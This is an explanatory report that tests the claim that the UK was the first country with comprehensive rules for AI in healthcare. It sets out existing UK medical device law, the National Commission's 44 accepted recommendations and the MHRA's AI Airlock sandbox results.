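# The UK's claim to be first with comprehensive rules for AI in healthcare

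## What did the UK do in October 2026, and what is the claim about it?

By September 2025 every stroke unit in England was using artificial intelligence (AI) to help interpret brain scans, according to the government announcement *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. Doctors in the UK also use AI tools to check for skin cancers or draft consultation notes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, oversees any of this software that has a medical purpose. On 6 October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission), an advisory body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier to work out how the rules should change.

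In one description of that decision, the UK is the first country to develop comprehensive rules for AI in healthcare. This combines three claims: that these are rules, that they are comprehensive, and that no other country developed such rules earlier.

### From launch to acceptance

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 with Alastair Denniston as chair. Denniston is a consultant eye doctor in the National Health Service (NHS) and a professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The government's page on the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists ten more members, including the head of the Health Foundation (a British health think tank), the head of an American coalition on AI in health, a radiologist from a Connecticut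 hospital group and the legal scholar Richard Susskind.

The government highlighted experts from Google and Microsoft when it announced the Commission. No member is listed as holding a post at either company, though Neil Lawrence holds a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *UK Forms National Commission to Regulate AI in Health Care* (2025), PYMNTS's summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that the plan was for the Commission to consult the two firms.

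The Commission had no statutory powers and could only make recommendations. The MHRA, which it advised, had also created it and supplied its secretariat. The MHRA calls the Commission independent, a description that fits its membership better than its ties to the agency, since none of the listed members works for the MHRA.

Over the following year the Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They included patients, clinicians, health service managers and technology developers. The Commission issued a public call for evidence, ran a nationally representative poll with Ipsos, and held roundtables with organisations such as the trade association techUK. Four expert working groups also contributed, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption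 of AI* (2026), a statement from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England's health service. The most intensive part was a set of workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York during March and April 2026. Across all this evidence, people broadly supported AI in healthcare, on condition that safety standards are strong, a human keeps meaningful oversight, and patients know when AI is used in their care.

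The MHRA said the consultation was the UK's largest to date on how to regulate healthcare technology. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) more cautiously called it "one of the most extensive" in the foreword to its report.

The report came out on 10 September 2026. Its central conclusion, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), was that regulation of AI in healthcare must become more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide. Lifecycle regulation follows a product from design through use and updates to withdrawal, rather than relying on one check before sale. System-wide regulation involves the hospitals and clinicians who use a product as well as the company that makes it.

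The government replied 26 days later. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations and gives initial next steps for each. Only one step took effect the same day, when the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, where developers and regulators test how real AI devices fare under the rules. According to the MHRA announcement reproduced in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the agency would issue draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and start consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how risky they are. It would also "explore" staged authorisation, which would allow limited, supervised use of a product while more evidence is gathered. A full roadmap with dates and responsibilities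 for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

This was the second time in under two years that the government had accepted such recommendations. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) records its response in March 2025 to an earlier set of 15 on AI as a medical device. The government accepted at least one of these only "in principle", and those it accepted included the aim of a "legislatively light" framework. Six months later the MHRA set up a commission to advise on a new framework.

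### Who called the UK first?

No known report from October 2026 calls the UK the first country to develop comprehensive rules for healthcare AI. A search can miss a broadcast, a social media post or an article behind a paywall, so someone may well have made the claim, but there is no sign that the government did.

The MHRA's announcement of 6 October commits the UK to "developing a world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation". Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, quoted the same words from the press release that day, and Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) repeated "world-leading" three weeks later. The term describes the quality of the approach, not whether the UK was first. The statement is also narrower than the claim in circulation, since "AI device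 regulation" leaves out much of what hospitals do with AI. Also on 6 October, Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reported the decision as support for a plan. *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), released that day by the Health Research Authority, the public body that oversees health research, does not claim that the UK was first. A week later, in the press release for its 2030 strategy, the MHRA (2026) spoke of making the UK "a leading place" to develop and use new medicines and technologies, which allows for other leading places.

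Earlier coverage used similar language. The closest match is Redacción Médica's *Reino Unido diseña un marco normativo inédito para vigilar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which described the UK as designing an "inédito" (unprecedented) framework on 16 September 2026, before the government had accepted anything. A year earlier, PYMNTS reported that Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, had told Bloomberg that no one had yet really worked out how to update medical device regulation for the AI era. Poddar (2025), in *UK sets up AI health commission to shape medical regulations by 2026*, wrote that the UK framework was expected to deliver a "comprehensive set of standards" for AI medical devices by 2026.

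The October phrase is close to a combination of Tallon's "no one yet" and Poddar's "comprehensive", and may have come from them, though this is a guess. Tallon's remark is weak evidence that no one had yet made rules, because it came from the head of an agency explaining why the agency needed to start work, and because both articles mention that the European Union had already passed an AI Act covering medical devices.

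In September and October 2026, the Commission and the government published a set of recommendations and a reply to them, not a rulebook. The launch publicity in September 2025 may have added to the confusion. The government spoke then of a "new regulatory rulebook" to be published in 2026, and Poddar reported that a final framework would go to parliament that year, with parts of it likely to need new legislation. A reader who remembered those promises could reasonably take the October headlines to mean that the rulebook had arrived.

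"The first country to develop rules" can mean the first to finish making them, as most people would understand it, or the first to begin. The government used the phrase in the second sense, since acceptance commits the UK to developing an approach. A country can spend years developing rules in that sense without having any new ones, and being first to start is a much smaller achievement than being first to finish.

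### The official "first" of June 2025

The UK does have an official claim to be first, but it is about joining an international network, not about having comprehensive rules. On 24 June 2025, the press release *UK MHRA leads safe use of AI in healthcare* announced that the UK had become the first country to join the HealthAI Global Regulatory Network. HealthAI, an international organisation that promotes responsible AI in health, was inviting ten "pioneer countries" to shape the network from the outset and expected others to follow the UK within months. Members share early warnings about safety problems, compare how AI tools perform in practice, work on common standards and get access to a global directory of registered AI health tools. HealthAI's chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, became a member of the Commission three months later.

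Joining such a network means cooperating with other regulators. It put no new duty on companies that make AI tools or hospitals that buy them, and being the first of ten invited members is little evidence of how the UK's own rules compare with other countries'. Still, the headline of that release contains "first country", "AI in healthcare" and "global", which make up most of the later claim's wording.

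The same release includes a second claim to be first. In its notes, the MHRA calls AI Airlock the world's first regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices, though the main text calls it only "a global leading example". A sandbox is a place to try products against rules, and the pilot phase included four technologies. The MHRA made a third version of the claim in September 2026, when it said that staged authorisation was designed to give UK patients "world-first access" to promising new models. This is a hope about how soon patients get products, and a country could achieve it with very few rules.

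### What a medical device is, and why AI fits badly

Most of the law that applies to medical AI was written for physical objects. A medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and that does not work mainly through chemistry in the body, as a drug does. Walking frames, hearing aids, ventilators and hip implants are all devices. Because the definition depends on the purpose the maker claims, software can be a device on its own. A program that examines a brain scan and reports a probable stroke is doing diagnostic work, but one that only stores the scan is not.

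Deciding whether a product counts as a medical device is called qualification, and some products are borderline. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It resembles a dictation machine if it only transcribes, but begins to resemble a device if it also summarises and suggests a diagnosis that no one mentioned in the consultation. Digital Health's *‘We can’t afford to wait years for AI regulation’ says Tallon* (2025) reported a speech on 1 October 2025 in which Tallon called the position of this technology "slightly ambiguous".

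Once a product qualifies, it is given a risk class, from Class I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to Class III, which determines how much checking it needs before sale. The maker of an ordinary Class I device can simply declare that it meets the rules (self-declaration), so an AI product in this class can reach doctors without anyone outside the company having checked it. Higher classes need a conformity assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Great Britain. Its assessors review the maker's evidence on safety and performance, and how the maker runs its design and production. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate and the maker can sell the product.

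This works reasonably well for a hip implant, because the implant a surgeon fits next year will be the same as the one the assessors examined, apart from manufacturing faults. They can't assume this about software, for several reasons.

A company may change an AI product after it passes assessment, for example by retraining the model on new data or altering the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The change may improve the product, but it is no longer quite the one that passed. Requiring a fresh assessment for every significant change would delay improvements, while requiring none would let the product in use gradually diverge from the one that was certified.

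The software's performance can also change when its surroundings do, even if the code stays the same. For example, a tool might find 95 of every 100 strokes when assessors examine the evidence, but only 85 after a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating an older population. The tool would still be certified, but ten more of every 100 stroke patients would go home undiagnosed or wait longer for treatment. Engineers call this model drift. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI tools in NHS hospitals, has said that performance can change once systems are in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the government made a similar point when it launched the Commission, saying that more things affect an AI system's performance over time, and across different groups of patients, than affect a pill or a piece of hardware.

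Generative AI, which produces new text or images, adds a further difficulty. Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, argued that such systems can behave differently in different circumstances and can evolve after deployment, so approving them once is not enough. A test before sale covers only a sample of what a system might be asked. It is hard to know what a good sample would be for a tool that responds to anything a clinician types, unlike one that answers a single question about one kind of scan.

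AI products are also developed much faster than medicines. A medicine takes many years to bring to market, and a regulator can set its pace accordingly. According to HTN, Tallon told a parliamentary inquiry that regulation had historically rested on four assumptions, which AI will change significantly. The first is that development takes a very long time.

The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that makers already have to carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and reporting evidence on how a device performs in use, and that the MHRA has added guidance on software to regulations dating from 2002. "One check" is therefore shorthand for a system that relies mainly on the check before sale, an emphasis the Commission wanted to change.

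### Three tests for the claim

The first test is whether these are binding rules. A rule here means a duty that a regulator or court can enforce. An Act of Parliament, or regulations made under one, can create such a duty. Guidance, in which the regulator explains to makers how it interprets existing law, is weaker. A sensible company follows it, but the obligation still comes from the law. A recommendation obliges nobody outside government, and a government that accepts one has only said that it intends to act.

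To be comprehensive, the rules must cover a product's whole life, including updates after sale and when it should be switched off. They must also cover the people who buy and use the product, as well as its makers. Device law falls mainly on makers, so a country could regulate every stage of a product's life and still have no rule on what a hospital must check before buying it, or on who answers for a harmful result when a doctor followed the software's advice. The Commission's report addresses both requirements, with one chapter on lifecycle regulation and another on responsibility across the health system. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation and sat on the Commission, said the "real test" is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor these tools at the scale now needed.

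The last test is whether any other country did it earlier, judged by the same standard. If an accepted recommendation counts as a rule for the UK, then accepted plans elsewhere count too, and some of them may be older. If only law in force counts, the UK's new framework does not yet have a date to compare. The European Union's regulations apply directly in 27 countries, so a UK first that depended on leaving them out would mean little, even though the EU itself is not a country. "Comprehensive" must also mean the same thing for everyone. A demanding definition makes it easier to say that other countries fell short, but the UK then has to meet it too, with rules it has already made.

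## Which rules already apply to AI in UK healthcare?

The UK had binding rules for medical AI long before October 2026. The most important are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no special provisions for AI. They cover any product with a medical purpose, so a program that looks for strokes comes under the same law as a wheelchair.

### The Medical Devices Regulations 2002

The UK made these Regulations while it was an EU member, to put three European directives from the 1990s into British law. The EU later replaced the directives with stricter regulations, but the main one did not fully apply until May 2021, a few months after the UK stopped following EU law. Great Britain therefore kept the older scheme, which dates from a time when most medical software ran inside a machine such as a scanner. Ministers can amend the scheme under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act, which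 became law in February 2021, according to the health department's report *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021* (DHSC, 2026).

A maker must register a device with the MHRA before selling it in Great Britain, whether the maker has declared its own compliance or an approved body has checked it, according to the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), published to gather views for the Commission. Registration puts the product on a list but does not mean that the MHRA has tested or approved it.

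### Why many AI products are in Class I

The classification rules were designed around physical contact. They depend on how long a device touches the body, whether it enters the body and whether it delivers energy, none of which applies to software. The Regulations treat a stand-alone program as an "active" device, meaning one that needs a power source. An active device goes into Class IIa or higher if it delivers treatment, allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital functions such as breathing. Active devices that fit none of the specific rules go into Class I.

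The class therefore depends heavily on what counts as direct diagnosis. Regulators have taken the term to mean that the software makes the diagnosis itself or supplies the decisive information. A program that reads chest X-rays and reports that a patient probably has lung cancer belongs in Class IIa and needs an outside check. Another program might give each X-ray an urgency score, with its maker stating that a radiologist will read every image and make the diagnosis. That maker can argue for Class I. Yet if the program wrongly puts a cancer patient at the bottom of the queue, the diagnosis may come weeks late, which could do as much harm as a wrong answer from the first program. The maker's description of its product can decide the class, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it belongs in Class I before it goes on sale.

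Class I devices still have to meet the safety requirements, and the MHRA can demand a maker's technical file or order a product off the market. Self-declaration seems reasonable for a program that reminds patients to take their tablets, but the same class can include software that affects who sees a doctor first. There seems to be no public count of AI products in Class I, so the claim that there are many is inferred from how the rules work. The EU has since rewritten its software rule to put most such products in a higher class, and the Commission wants the UK to reclassify them too.

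### Duties after sale

Since June 2025, makers of devices sold in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products in use. According to the MHRA, each maker must have and follow a surveillance plan. It must report serious incidents to the agency, investigate them and report what it finds. If a product needs correcting, the maker must act and warn its customers. It must also tell the MHRA when less serious incidents become significantly more common, and write safety reports whose form depends on the device's risk class. These duties also apply to self-declared devices.

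The MHRA's *2025 in medtech* (2025), a blog post on the year's work, says that manufacturers have submitted more incident reports since the rules took effect, and describes this as a sign that the rules are working. The increase suggests that manufacturers are complying. It is weaker evidence that faults in AI are being found sooner, because the statement covers all kinds of devices and reports would be likely to rise anyway once the law required more of them.

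The MHRA also needs money to act on what it receives. In January 2026 a minister told parliament that the agency's existing fee, which companies paid with each application, did not cover the surveillance the government wanted. The plan was to introduce an annual fee from April 2026, partly subsidised in its first year, and to recover full costs from 2027–28, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces parliamentary debates.

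For AI, the bigger weakness is that incident reporting only works if someone notices an incident. If a stroke tool starts to miss more strokes than it used to, a doctor who learns of one missed stroke sees an ordinary misdiagnosis, like those that happened before AI. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare the tool's results with what later happened to the patients. The hospital holds those records, but the maker has the surveillance duties. Hospital staff can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but when the MHRA (2026) summarised the responses to the call for evidence, it found that some healthcare professionals did not know the scheme covers devices.

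### How foreign devices reach Great Britain

A medical device sold in Great Britain needs either a UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark, which shows that it meets British rules, or a CE mark, which shows that it meets the EU's. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in the UK carry a CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). That figure covers all devices, and the share among AI products could be quite different.

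The UK meant to accept the CE mark only temporarily. Under current law, acceptance ends on 30 June 2028 or 30 June 2030, depending on the device, according to the law firm McDermott. On 21 October 2026, 15 days after accepting the Commission's recommendations, the government said it would indefinitely recognise devices that meet current EU law. According to Ross Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026), this effectively shelves the plan to require a separate UK mark for these devices by 2030. The change still needs legislation. The MHRA wants it approved before the June 2028 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026).

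The public consultation on this plan drew 1,056 responses. EconoTimes reports that 608 supported recognition for all the devices covered, 335 opposed it, and 102 wanted a narrower version. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition, and the government recorded concerns about safety oversight and accountability if there is no British review. Supporters argue that checking the same device twice adds cost and could interrupt supply. Steve Lee of ABHI, a medical technology trade body, told Healthcare Today that avoiding unnecessary duplication is fundamental to companies' investment decisions.

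The supporters have a good case when the device is a hip implant, because a second set of assessors would probably find little that the first had missed. Their case is weaker for AI, because a tool's accuracy depends on the scanners and patients it is used with, and results from hospitals in Munich may not hold in Bradford. But a British approved body might not test the tool on British patients either. Monitoring the tool after sale would do more to address this problem than a second certificate.

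The MHRA also plans a route called international reliance, in which a UK approved body would review a device more lightly, giving weight to a foreign regulator's decision. By contrast, when Great Britain recognises a CE mark, no one in Britain reviews the device before sale. The reliance route would cover devices already approved in Australia, Canada or the United States, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The MHRA at first intended to exclude software, but Rory Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* reported that it had reversed this, so an AI product with US clearance could use the route.

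Reliance is not available yet. It is part of draft regulations that would also update the requirements devices must meet before sale. In March 2026 the MHRA (2026) planned to put them before parliament between July and September. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* later gave expected dates of December 2026 for adoption, June 2027 for the regulations to take effect and 2028 for reliance. Another law firm, Reed Smith, expects the reliance routes to open in 2027. Makers of most devices would get three years to adapt after the regulations take effect, so with a June 2027 start some products could remain under the old requirements until 2030.

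### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows EU medical device law. When the UK left the EU, the two sides agreed that Northern Ireland would keep EU rules for most goods, to avoid checks at the land border with Ireland. A device sold there needs a CE mark, so a company whose product has only a self-declared UKCA mark can sell it in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland.

It is hard to describe the UK as having a single set of rules, because a new British requirement for checks before sale would apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland would continue to use the EU's requirements.

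### How distinctive can UK rules be?

Once CE recognition is permanent, British checks before sale would mainly bind companies that choose the UKCA route. If the UK required every AI tool to be tested on NHS data before sale, a company with a CE mark could ignore the requirement and still sell to hospitals across Great Britain. If the UK instead made its rules easier than the EU's, a company might launch in Britain first, but it would still need a CE mark to sell in France or Northern Ireland.

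The MHRA seems to have planned for this. It wants UKCA to become a specialist route for products that are new to the world market, including AI, according to Health Tech World's *MHRA launches a consultation on indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). That focus is sensible, because a national regulator has no foreign decision to rely on when no one has yet approved a product. But the UK's own approach would then cover a small part of the market. Even there, the law may resemble the EU's, since the draft regulations "closely align" Great Britain with current EU device law, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*.

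The UK has more freedom to regulate devices once they are on sale, because CE-marked devices must also follow British surveillance rules. But the MHRA would know less about them than about devices that a UK approved body had examined. JD Supra's *UK MHRA consults on Indefinite Recognition of CE Marked Medical Devices* notes that the agency would need to consider further changes, such as access to manufacturers' audits and technical files, to keep sufficient oversight.

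The UK could move further from the European model. In September 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would let ministers create a licensing system for devices. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the MHRA could then license products itself instead of leaving this to approved bodies. The current law would stay in place until ministers used this power.

### Who governs how AI is used?

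Device law mostly covers AI products before they reach hospitals. Several bodies oversee the people and organisations that then use the products, though most of these bodies were set up for other purposes.

The closest thing to a rule for hospitals is a set of two clinical safety standards in the English NHS. One applies to companies that make health software and the other to organisations that deploy it. Each requires a clinician trained in safety to oversee the work, a log of what could go wrong, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike the 2002 Regulations, the standards also cover software that is not a medical device. They do not specify how accurate an AI tool must be or how often a hospital must measure its accuracy.

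The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a technology is useful enough for the NHS to pay for. According to the MHRA, a NICE recommendation can lead to funding and use across the country. But a company can sell its product without one, and hospitals can buy tools that NICE has never examined.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects health services in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates. CQC inspectors look at the service as a whole, and AI software may be a small part of it. In an early trial of how to regulate machine learning in diagnostic services, the CQC found it was not collecting the information it needed to assess those services properly.

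Professional regulators deal with individuals. The General Medical Council can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise, and a doctor who follows bad advice from a computer is still responsible for the decision. The council has no power over the company that wrote the software.

Data protection law applies to everyone who handles patient records, including AI companies. The MHRA advises the parties to agree on their responsibilities and assess the privacy risks before they share data. These rules can stop a company from misusing a patient's scan, but they don't ensure that an AI tool reads the scan correctly.

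Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners and its AI tool begins to miss lung cancers. The maker must investigate serious incidents, but no one has reported any. The hospital wrote a safety case when it installed the tool and may not have looked at it since. The CQC might not inspect the department for years, and the professional regulators would step in only if someone complained about a particular doctor. Each could have a relevant duty, but nobody would clearly be responsible for checking whether the tool still works as well as it did last year. If a patient sued, the hospital could blame the tool and the maker could blame the new scanners.

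Some AI falls outside most of these rules. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose is not a medical device, even if many people ask it health questions, and there is no hospital or doctor involved to regulate. Just under one in ten people use a chatbot as their most frequent source of health information, according to a survey the MHRA cites. The MHRA acknowledged that a future framework should consider tools outside device law.

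### What the call for evidence found

The Commission's call for evidence ran from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses. Of those who gave their status, 511 answered as individuals and 238 for organisations, according to the MHRA. Most of the individuals (59%) were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. Among the organisations, 62% did not develop healthcare AI, 21% were developing a product and 16% already had one on the market. Respondents included Microsoft, Medtronic, Privacy International and the CQC.

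Anyone could respond, and every question was optional. People who worry about AI, or who sell it, had more reason to take part than people with no strong view, so the results do not measure British public opinion. They are more useful for comparing groups, and the MHRA published separate figures for patients and the public, healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry.

| Part of the framework | Called it insufficient (lowest to highest group) | Industry respondents who called it sufficient |
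|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 58–81% | not stated |
| Clinical evidence | 57–65% | 20% |
| Data governance and privacy | 37–82% | 48% |
| Post-market surveillance | 61–68% | 23% |
| Transparency | 54–83% | 22% |

The industry answers are the most informative because companies usually have an interest in lighter regulation, yet a majority of industry respondents called the framework insufficient on everything except data governance. Among patients and members of the public, 81% found the safety standards insufficient, but few people know what those standards require, so the figure may reflect distrust of AI as much as any fault in the law.

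"Insufficient" did not always mean "too weak". When asked in the call for evidence how the framework affects innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals more often called it loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while healthcare providers more often called it restrictive (48%) than loose (38%). More than half of every group wanted at least significant reform, so the Commission could fairly report wide support for change, but the groups would not all welcome the same changes.

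Three quarters of patients and the public said that existing liability laws are unfit for AI, as did about half of healthcare professionals and providers. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the laws work in most cases but leave liability uncertain in others, and only 14% considered them sufficient.

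## How would AI devices be approved and monitored under the accepted recommendations?

The first chapter of the Commission's report is about proportionate lifecycle regulation, where "proportionate" means riskier products get more checking. Makers would still have to show their products are safe before selling them. They would also agree future updates in advance, report regularly on how well their products work, and face fines for breaking the rules. The MHRA has already tried some of these ideas on real products in its AI Airlock programme, so there is some evidence about which would be hard to carry out.

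### What the AI Airlock has tested

The AI Airlock pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). It covered errors, monitoring after deployment, and how much a system must reveal about its recommendations to keep clinicians' confidence, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost*.

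The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for Phase 2, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the products and the questions they raised.

| Product | What it does | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Ambient scribe | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| Nu & Aegis (from Numan) | Chat and monitoring for people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
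| Safe Summarisation (from NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can an NHS data platform support monitoring and updates? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a tool for a rare disease? |
| DeepX AI | Triages possible skin cancers | Does the tool work equally well on all skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy are appropriate? |
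| Octopath | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | How should makers evaluate and retrain such tools? |

Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through more than one kind of test. The other four were "simulation only", which in AI Airlock means a roundtable discussion, such as the one on monitoring and updates described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. The companies also wrote the case studies of their own products, although the MHRA discussed the evidence with outside experts. As a result, the programme is better at finding problems with the rules than at measuring how common they are.

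### Is the product a medical device?

A maker first states its software's intended purpose, which largely determines whether the software qualifies as a medical device. The Commission wants to update the definition of a medical device to clarify which software it covers, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

Robinson (2026) reports in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* that the Commission also wants the MHRA to consider a "function-based approach". This could mean regulating each function of a product separately, so that device law would cover a scribe's diagnostic feature but not its dictation feature. It could also mean giving more weight to what a product does than to what its maker says about it. The MHRA will have to choose between these quite different reforms, or combine them, in its 2027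 consultation.

Ambient scribes show the risk of relying on the maker's statement of purpose. HTN reports that the MHRA recently confirmed in guidance that some scribes fall outside device law if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. But a scribe that runs on a large language model sometimes produces content outside its stated purpose, which could include a diagnosis the doctor never made. In tests on real consultations, about 39% of notes from the scribe TORTUS showed signs of such content with its guardrails off, and 20% with them on. TORTUS is currently a self-declared Class I device, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

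Numan's weight-loss product raised a similar problem, because it combined features that each looked harmless. Workshop participants treated general diet advice as wellness, but changed their minds when the product explained a person's test results and remembered their history as part of clinical care. They gave weight to disclaimers when discussing intended purpose in the abstract, but mostly ignored them when they saw how a product would work.

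This is good evidence for looking at function, but it doesn't show where the line should be. If a fifth of a scribe's notes go beyond its purpose, the scribe might count as a diagnostic device, or as a note-taking tool that makes mistakes. The MHRA accepts that it needs to clarify what "direct diagnosis" means for software that writes in ordinary language. A program that tells a patient she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia is more clearly diagnosing her than one that says her haemoglobin is low, but she might act the same way on either message.

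### Which class does it belong in?

The Commission found that makers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. It concluded that some of these products may need oversight beyond self-registration before anyone uses them. It recommended a classification system that takes account of clinical risk and the device's whole life, with a proportionate approach to low-risk products.

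Tablet reminders would presumably stay in Class I, while a program that ranks X-rays by urgency might move to Class IIa and need an outside check. "Oversight beyond self-registration" could also mean a lighter check, such as a short review by the MHRA.

Makers of Class I devices state what their products are intended to do, but nobody verifies these statements before sale. Some members of the AI Airlock's expert committee suggested publishing them alongside the registrations. This would cost little, and a hospital could then compare what a product does with what its maker told the regulator, although this would not show whether the product works.

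The MHRA has been considering changes to classification for years. In *Chapter 10* of an earlier consultation, it asked whether to create an "airlock classification rule" for software whose risks are not well understood. By April 2024 it expected to move some AI software into higher classes, according to BioWorld's *UK MHRA expects to up-classify some AI device software*. The consultation on the Commission's version is due to begin about three years after that.

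### What evidence would the maker need?

The Commission wants regulators to consider benefits along with risks, and to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. Health equity means a product should not work well for some groups of patients and badly for others. Manufacturers would therefore probably have to submit results for different patient groups as well as overall results.

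An overall score can hide a large gap between groups of patients. Suppose a tool finds 97% of skin cancers in patients with light skin and 77% in patients with dark skin. If nine in ten of the cancers in the test data come from patients with light skin, the tool finds 95% overall. DeepX's case study covered this problem, the shortage of UK data on some groups, and whether data from other countries could make up for that shortage when a maker monitors its tool. Foreign data might work for skin tone, but it would be less helpful where the difference comes from British scanners or referral habits. There also seems to be no agreed limit on how large a gap between groups can be.

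Even the right answer can be hard to determine. Octopath's makers reported that it detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. An assessor who scored the tool by how often it agreed with pathologists would count these as errors, but an assessor who trusted the tool would need another way to find its errors.

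PANProfiler's case study proposed a national reference dataset for testing such products, with borderline cases and slides from a range of laboratories. Regulators would have to keep it separate from the data that companies use to build their models, since a model can score well on cases it was trained on. The workshop left open who would own the dataset, pay for it and keep it up to date.

AI devices could also be compared with existing care. Some members of the expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not promise that their own notes met this standard. Workshop participants preferred a measure that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are. This makes sense, because a simple error count would treat a misspelled street name the same as a wrong dose.

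### Agreeing updates in advance

Today a maker whose device has a certificate must decide whether each change is significant. If it is, the maker may have to notify its approved body or go through another assessment. The guidance on this is old, and approved bodies are still working out how to apply it to AI. PANProfiler's makers improved their training data and model to produce version 1.1. It performed better than version 1.0 but had the same purpose and risk class. They concluded that the current rules could in principle cover such an update, but that clearer guidance is needed.

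The Commission recommends that the MHRA create a way to authorise changes to devices in advance. The usual method is a predetermined change control plan, which the US already accepts. It lets a maker update a device within agreed limits without a new application. The maker would submit the plan with its original evidence, and the approved body would assess both together.

NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation covers changes to the prompt (the instructions the software gives its language model), the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring system. Each kind of change has its own triggers, required evidence and human sign-off. An update can go ahead only if the new version passes checks on how often it invents facts, whether the patient's record supports its statements, and whether it leaves anything out. NHS England would use the same measures to monitor the tool in daily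 use, which would also show whether an earlier update had caused harm.

The hard part is deciding what a plan may include. The MHRA found that the type of technical change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Replacing a language model might be a minor change if the new one is from the same family, but a major one if it reasons differently. DeepX described a change that would leave the model and its diagnoses the same but remove the step where a clinician confirms them and might catch a mistake.

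Makers may also not control every change to their products. Many use another company's language model, whose behaviour can shift in ways that are hard to tie to a particular update. The Commission wants a way to identify which AI devices are in use and which version each hospital has. This would help investigators connect a run of errors with an update, provided the supplier tells the maker when its model changes.

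Draft regulations published in 2026 provide for change control plans, but only for products that an approved body oversees. This excludes Class I devices and most tests on patient samples, including PANProfiler. The maker of a self-declared product has less need of a plan because no outside body approved the first version, so it can release a major update on its own judgement. A company whose product was assessed externally has to stay within agreed limits. Moving more AI into Class IIa would therefore change how those products are updated as well as how they first reach the market.

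### Should new models start with L-plates?

The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, in which a new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe and effective in practice, it would get fuller authorisation. The Commission compares this to L-plates, the signs that learner drivers in the UK must display while they drive under supervision.

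The first users would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN, and additional risk controls would apply while the maker gathered evidence. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce the scheme, but the government has committed only to exploring it. It has not decided whether the MHRA or an approved body would grant the first permission, how much evidence a maker would need, or how long the provisional stage could last.

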